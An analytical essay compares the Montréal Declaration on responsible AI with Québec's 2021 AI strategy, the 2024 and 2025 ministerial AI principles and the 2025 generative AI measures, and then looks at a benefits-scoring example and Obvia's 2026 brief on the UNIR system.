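The Secrétariat du Conseil du trésor (Treasury Board secretariat) published its *Stratégie d’intégration de l’intelligence artificielle dans l’administration publique 2021-2026* in June 2021, six months before the ministry opened. The strategy takes all seven of its definitions from the Declaration, including the definition of AI. It also lists the Declaration's ten values and presents them as useful to organisations writing rules. It does not name Mila, IVADO or Obvia.

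The strategy also drew on other sources. It refers to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, more often than to the Declaration, and it describes the federal directive on automated decisions. Its five principles are about running a government well: better services, support for employees, fairness and privacy, human responsibility for decisions, and close ties with Québec's AI experts. The strategy was a political commitment, not a legal instrument, so it placed no enforceable duty on schools or hospitals.

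The action plan published with it, the Secrétariat du Conseil du trésor's *Stratégie d’intégration de l’intelligence artificielle dans l’administration publique 2021-2026 Mesures clés 2021-2023* (2021), left open whether the government would join the Declaration or adopt its own principles. The plan mentions Obvia once, as a possible partner in explaining government AI to the public.

The government was still deciding its position on the Declaration when the ministry took over the strategy. Silvestre Pinheiro (2022), in *L'éthique de l'intelligence artificielle*, describes a student internship that began at the secretariat in September 2021 and ended at the new ministry in January 2022. The intern's tasks included helping to work out that position. By then 200 organisations had signed the Declaration, including the City of Montréal, Québec's privacy regulator and its international relations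 ministry.

### The Statement of Principles, 2024 and 2025

In the end the ministry wrote its own principles. Gazette officielle du Québec's *Arrêté numéro 2024-02 du ministre de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique* (2024) contains ten of them:

- respect for people and the rule of law
- inclusion and equity
- reliability and robustness
- security
- efficiency, effectiveness and relevance
- sustainability
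- transparency
- explainability
- responsibility
- competence.

The text doesn't mention the Declaration or any of the three institutes. It lists the ministry's branch for the ethical use of AI and data as its author. It uses the OECD's definition of AI, whereas the 2021 strategy used the Declaration's.

Legally, the principles are orientations, the weaker of the two kinds of direction the minister can give. Officials can audit whether public bodies follow them, but the order sets no penalties and gives citizens no way to complain. Each principle comes with an example of how a public body could show compliance. For transparency, the body could display a label telling users that an AI system generated the service.

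Gilles Bélanger signed the replacement on 3 December 2025. It changed the principles but not their legal force, because it replaced only the annex to the 2024 order. Gazette officielle du Québec's *Arrêté numéro 2025-02 du ministre de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique* (2025) still names none of the four, and it adds two principles:

- **Autonomy and human supervision.** People must keep an active role in supervising AI and making decisions, especially when a system can act on its own. A public body could comply by having staff approve critical actions and by installing an emergency stop.
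- **Digital sovereignty.** Public bodies should try to depend less on foreign suppliers. Where possible, they should favour Québec or other Canadian companies whose services run on computers in Québec.

The ministry also rewrote the principle of responsibility. The 2024 version included a vague responsibility for making sure systems work properly. Under the 2025 version, public bodies remain entirely responsible for what their AI systems do, even when the systems operate autonomously.

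The transparency rules are weaker in the 2025 Statement than in the 2024 edition. Public bodies were previously supposed to tell people about the nature and scope of an AI system and when they were using it. Now they are only supposed to tell people that they use one. The 2025 Statement is therefore further from the Declaration on openness, although it is closer on human control.

### The generative AI measures

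Two days after Bélanger signed the order, Stéphane Le Bouyonnec, the deputy minister and chief information officer, issued instructions on generative AI. Gouvernement du Québec's *Mesures applicables lors de l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative* (2025) names none of the four either, but it has more legal force than the Statement. Public bodies must comply, although they had up to six months to phase in the measures, and the chief information officer can grant exemptions.

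The measures are also more practical. Before deploying a generative AI system, a public body must train the staff who will use it and test how the system handles questions likely to produce false or biased answers. It must assess the privacy risks even if the system does not seem to use personal information. Staff may not enter confidential information into public tools such as the online version of ChatGPT.

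The Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique wrote the *Guide d’application des mesures applicables lors de l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative* (2025) to help public bodies apply the measures. For high-risk projects, the guide suggests a risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency.

### The two lists side by side

The table compares the Declaration with the 2025 Statement. A "close" match means the two make similar demands. A "partial" match means they cover the same subject but the Declaration goes much further. Some of these ratings are debatable.

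| Montréal Declaration | 2025 Statement | Match | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Responsibility; autonomy and human supervision | Close | The Declaration leaves final decisions that affect someone's life to a human |
| Prudence | Reliability and robustness; security | Close | The Declaration opens test results to the authorities and others concerned |
| Democratic participation | Transparency; explainability | Partial | The Statement has no public access to code and no public deliberation |
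| Privacy | Respect for people and the rule of law | Partial | The Declaration adds a right to disconnect and limits on profiling |
| Equity | Inclusion and equity; reliability and robustness | Partial | The Declaration aims to reduce social and economic inequality |
| Diversity | Inclusion and equity | Partial | The Declaration also covers filter bubbles and monopolies |
| Sustainable development | Sustainability | Partial | The Declaration covers energy, waste and biodiversity |
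| Well-being | None | Declaration only | |
| Respect for autonomy | None | Declaration only | |
| Solidarity | None | Declaration only | |
| None | Efficiency, effectiveness and relevance | Statement only | |
| None | Competence | Statement only | |
| None | Digital sovereignty | Statement only | |

The word "autonomy" is in both lists but means different things. In the Declaration it is a person's freedom to live as they choose, without an AI system steering or monitoring them. In the Statement it is mostly an AI system's ability to act by itself, which is a reason for people to supervise it.

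Some of the differences are reasonable. The Declaration is for everyone who develops or uses AI, so it has to cover social media and working conditions in mines. The Statement is for public bodies, which have to train their employees and avoid wasting money. But this does not explain the gap on democratic participation, because several of the Declaration's clauses on that subject are specifically about government. One would make the code of public decision-making algorithms available to everyone unless someone could easily misuse it to cause serious harm. Another would give citizens a say in the objectives and limits of public AI systems that greatly affect their lives.

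### Did the Declaration influence the Statement?

The similarities are weak evidence of the Declaration's influence, because many other texts address the same topics. The OECD's principles include transparency, explainability, robustness and accountability. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics covers proportionality, sustainability, human oversight and public awareness, all of which have some counterpart in the Statement. Québec's access and privacy law, which the Statement cites, already requires public bodies to assess the privacy risks of some AI projects.

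Silvestre Pinheiro compared 12 AI strategies, from the European Union and 11 countries. All 12 included transparency and explainability, and 11 included responsibility. The ministry could therefore have arrived at most of its list without the Declaration.

Better evidence would be something that points to the Declaration and not to these other texts. There are three obvious places to look.

The citations are evidence for the Declaration's influence in 2021, but against it afterwards. The Statement's footnotes refer to the OECD, the Québec and Canadian charters of rights, and the Québec public service's declaration of values, but not to the Montréal Declaration. This does not prove that the drafters ignored it, but they cited a different source for their definition of AI than the 2021 strategy did.

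The internship report is the closest thing to a drafting record. It shows that the ministry's staff studied the Declaration, alongside material from UNESCO, the European Commission and many governments. However, the report was a student's research project, not a draft of the rules, and the internship ended almost two and a half years before the first Statement.

The Statement's passage on helping employees whose jobs AI will transform is very close to one in the 2021 strategy, and both texts warn that bias could "reinforce various forms of discrimination". The drafters probably worked from the strategy, so some of the Declaration's ideas may have reached the Statement indirectly. The strategy gives this warning shortly after its summary of the Declaration, but also after a summary of the OECD's work. I found no equally distinctive phrase that the Statement shares with the Declaration alone.

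The Statement credits a branch of the ministry but no individuals, so its credits don't show whether any of the Declaration's 18 drafters worked on it. Three of those drafters, Langlois, Jocelyn Maclure and Catherine Régis, helped lead the Innovation Council's consultation. That gave them a way to influence the ministry, but it doesn't show that they shaped the Statement.

Early drafts of the Statement, or comments on them from Mila, IVADO or Obvia, could settle the question. Without them, the most likely explanation is that the Declaration was one of several texts the ministry's staff knew, and probably not the main one.

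### An example: sorting benefit applications

Suppose a government agency trains a model on old benefit applications to score new ones by how likely they are to contain errors. The agency pays applicants with low scores within days and refers high-scoring applications to an investigator. One applicant, a single parent who has moved three times in a year, gets a high score and waits six weeks for the money.

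Under the Declaration, which is not legally binding, the agency should tell the applicant if an AI system made a decision affecting them. It should explain the most important factors, such as the three moves, in ordinary language. A human should make the final decision, because it affects the applicant's quality of life. The model should not discriminate against poor people or immigrants. The agency should also publish the model's code, unless that would create a serious danger, and let citizens debate what the model is for. If it later finds a fault, it should tell the people affected.

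The 2025 Statement covers the first part of this list fairly well. The agency should disclose that it uses AI, check its data for bias, keep people involved in decisions and take full responsibility for the results. It should explain predictions as well as decisions, which is useful here because the score itself caused the delay. The agency must also assess the privacy risks and declare the project to the ministry. If it let the model reject applications without human involvement, the access and privacy law would require it to inform applicants and give them the main reasons if they asked.

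The Statement does not require the agency to publish the code, consult citizens or tell applicants about errors. It also gives the single parent no way to challenge the score.

The stricter generative AI measures would not cover this model, because it only makes predictions and the Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique excludes predictive AI from its guide. If the agency used a chatbot to summarise the same applications, it would first have to test the chatbot for false answers and train its staff. The ministry's rules are therefore firmer for the chatbot than for the model that decides which applicants wait for their money. The directive the ministry promised on automated decisions could have closed this gap.

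### Obvia's brief to the ombudsman

Obvia raised similar concerns in July 2026 in a brief to the Protecteur du citoyen, Québec's ombudsman. *Encadrer l’usage de l’IA dans les services publics* (Nantel, Poisson and colleagues, 2026) draws on five of the Declaration's principles: equity, privacy, democratic participation, responsibility and prudence. Eight years after the Declaration's publication, Québec researchers were still using it as a standard to judge the government.

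The brief's main example is UNIR, a system that the employment and social solidarity ministry uses to manage social assistance files. An algorithm assigns tasks to whichever employees are available across Québec. Recipients no longer have their own caseworker and may have to explain their situation repeatedly. The brief also reports delays, administrative errors and lost documents. The television programme *Enquête* investigated the system in March 2026.

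UNIR also illustrates a possible gap in the rules. The Statement applies only to systems that meet the OECD's definition of AI, which requires them to infer from data how to produce a result. An algorithm that follows fixed instructions might not be covered, even if it causes the same problems for someone on social assistance. The brief does not establish which kind of system UNIR is, but Nantel and colleagues argue that many of the risks are the same for both.

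They also question how much protection a human decision-maker provides. Canada's immigration department used a tool called Chinook that could sort visa applications by risk. Officers saw that an application was high-risk but not why, and the tool may have led them to refuse more study permits. An investigator in the benefits example could similarly trust the score too much.

The brief criticises the digital ministry more directly on two points, the first of which is sovereignty. The ministry had given Amazon Web Services more than $400 million in contracts, and US law can force American companies to hand over data stored in Québec. The contracts fit badly with the ministry's stated aim of depending less on foreign suppliers.

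The second is public participation. In October 2024, the government announced an online consultation on digital identity and AI in its services, with discussion groups to follow, but then cancelled it. The ministry's contract with SOM was apparently for this consultation. Trust was already low. In a 2025 survey, nearly 45% of respondents did not support the Québec government's use of AI.

Obvia's recommendations include:

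- offline services that are as fast and as good as the digital ones
- independent audits of security and data protection
- privacy assessments from the design stage, and caution about foreign suppliers
- data practices that respect the rights of Indigenous peoples
- permanent forums where citizens can discuss AI in public services
- clear ways to identify, challenge and correct algorithmic errors
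- training that helps civil servants question an AI system's advice.

The ministry's rules already cover some of the proposals, especially those on training, privacy assessments and foreign suppliers. The proposals on audits, public forums and challenging errors would add the most to the rules, and they are closest to the parts of the Declaration that the Statement left out.

It is unclear whether the government has responded. The ombudsman can investigate public services and recommend changes but cannot impose them, so Obvia's proposals would still need support from Alain Therrien or Anne Nguyen to become rules.
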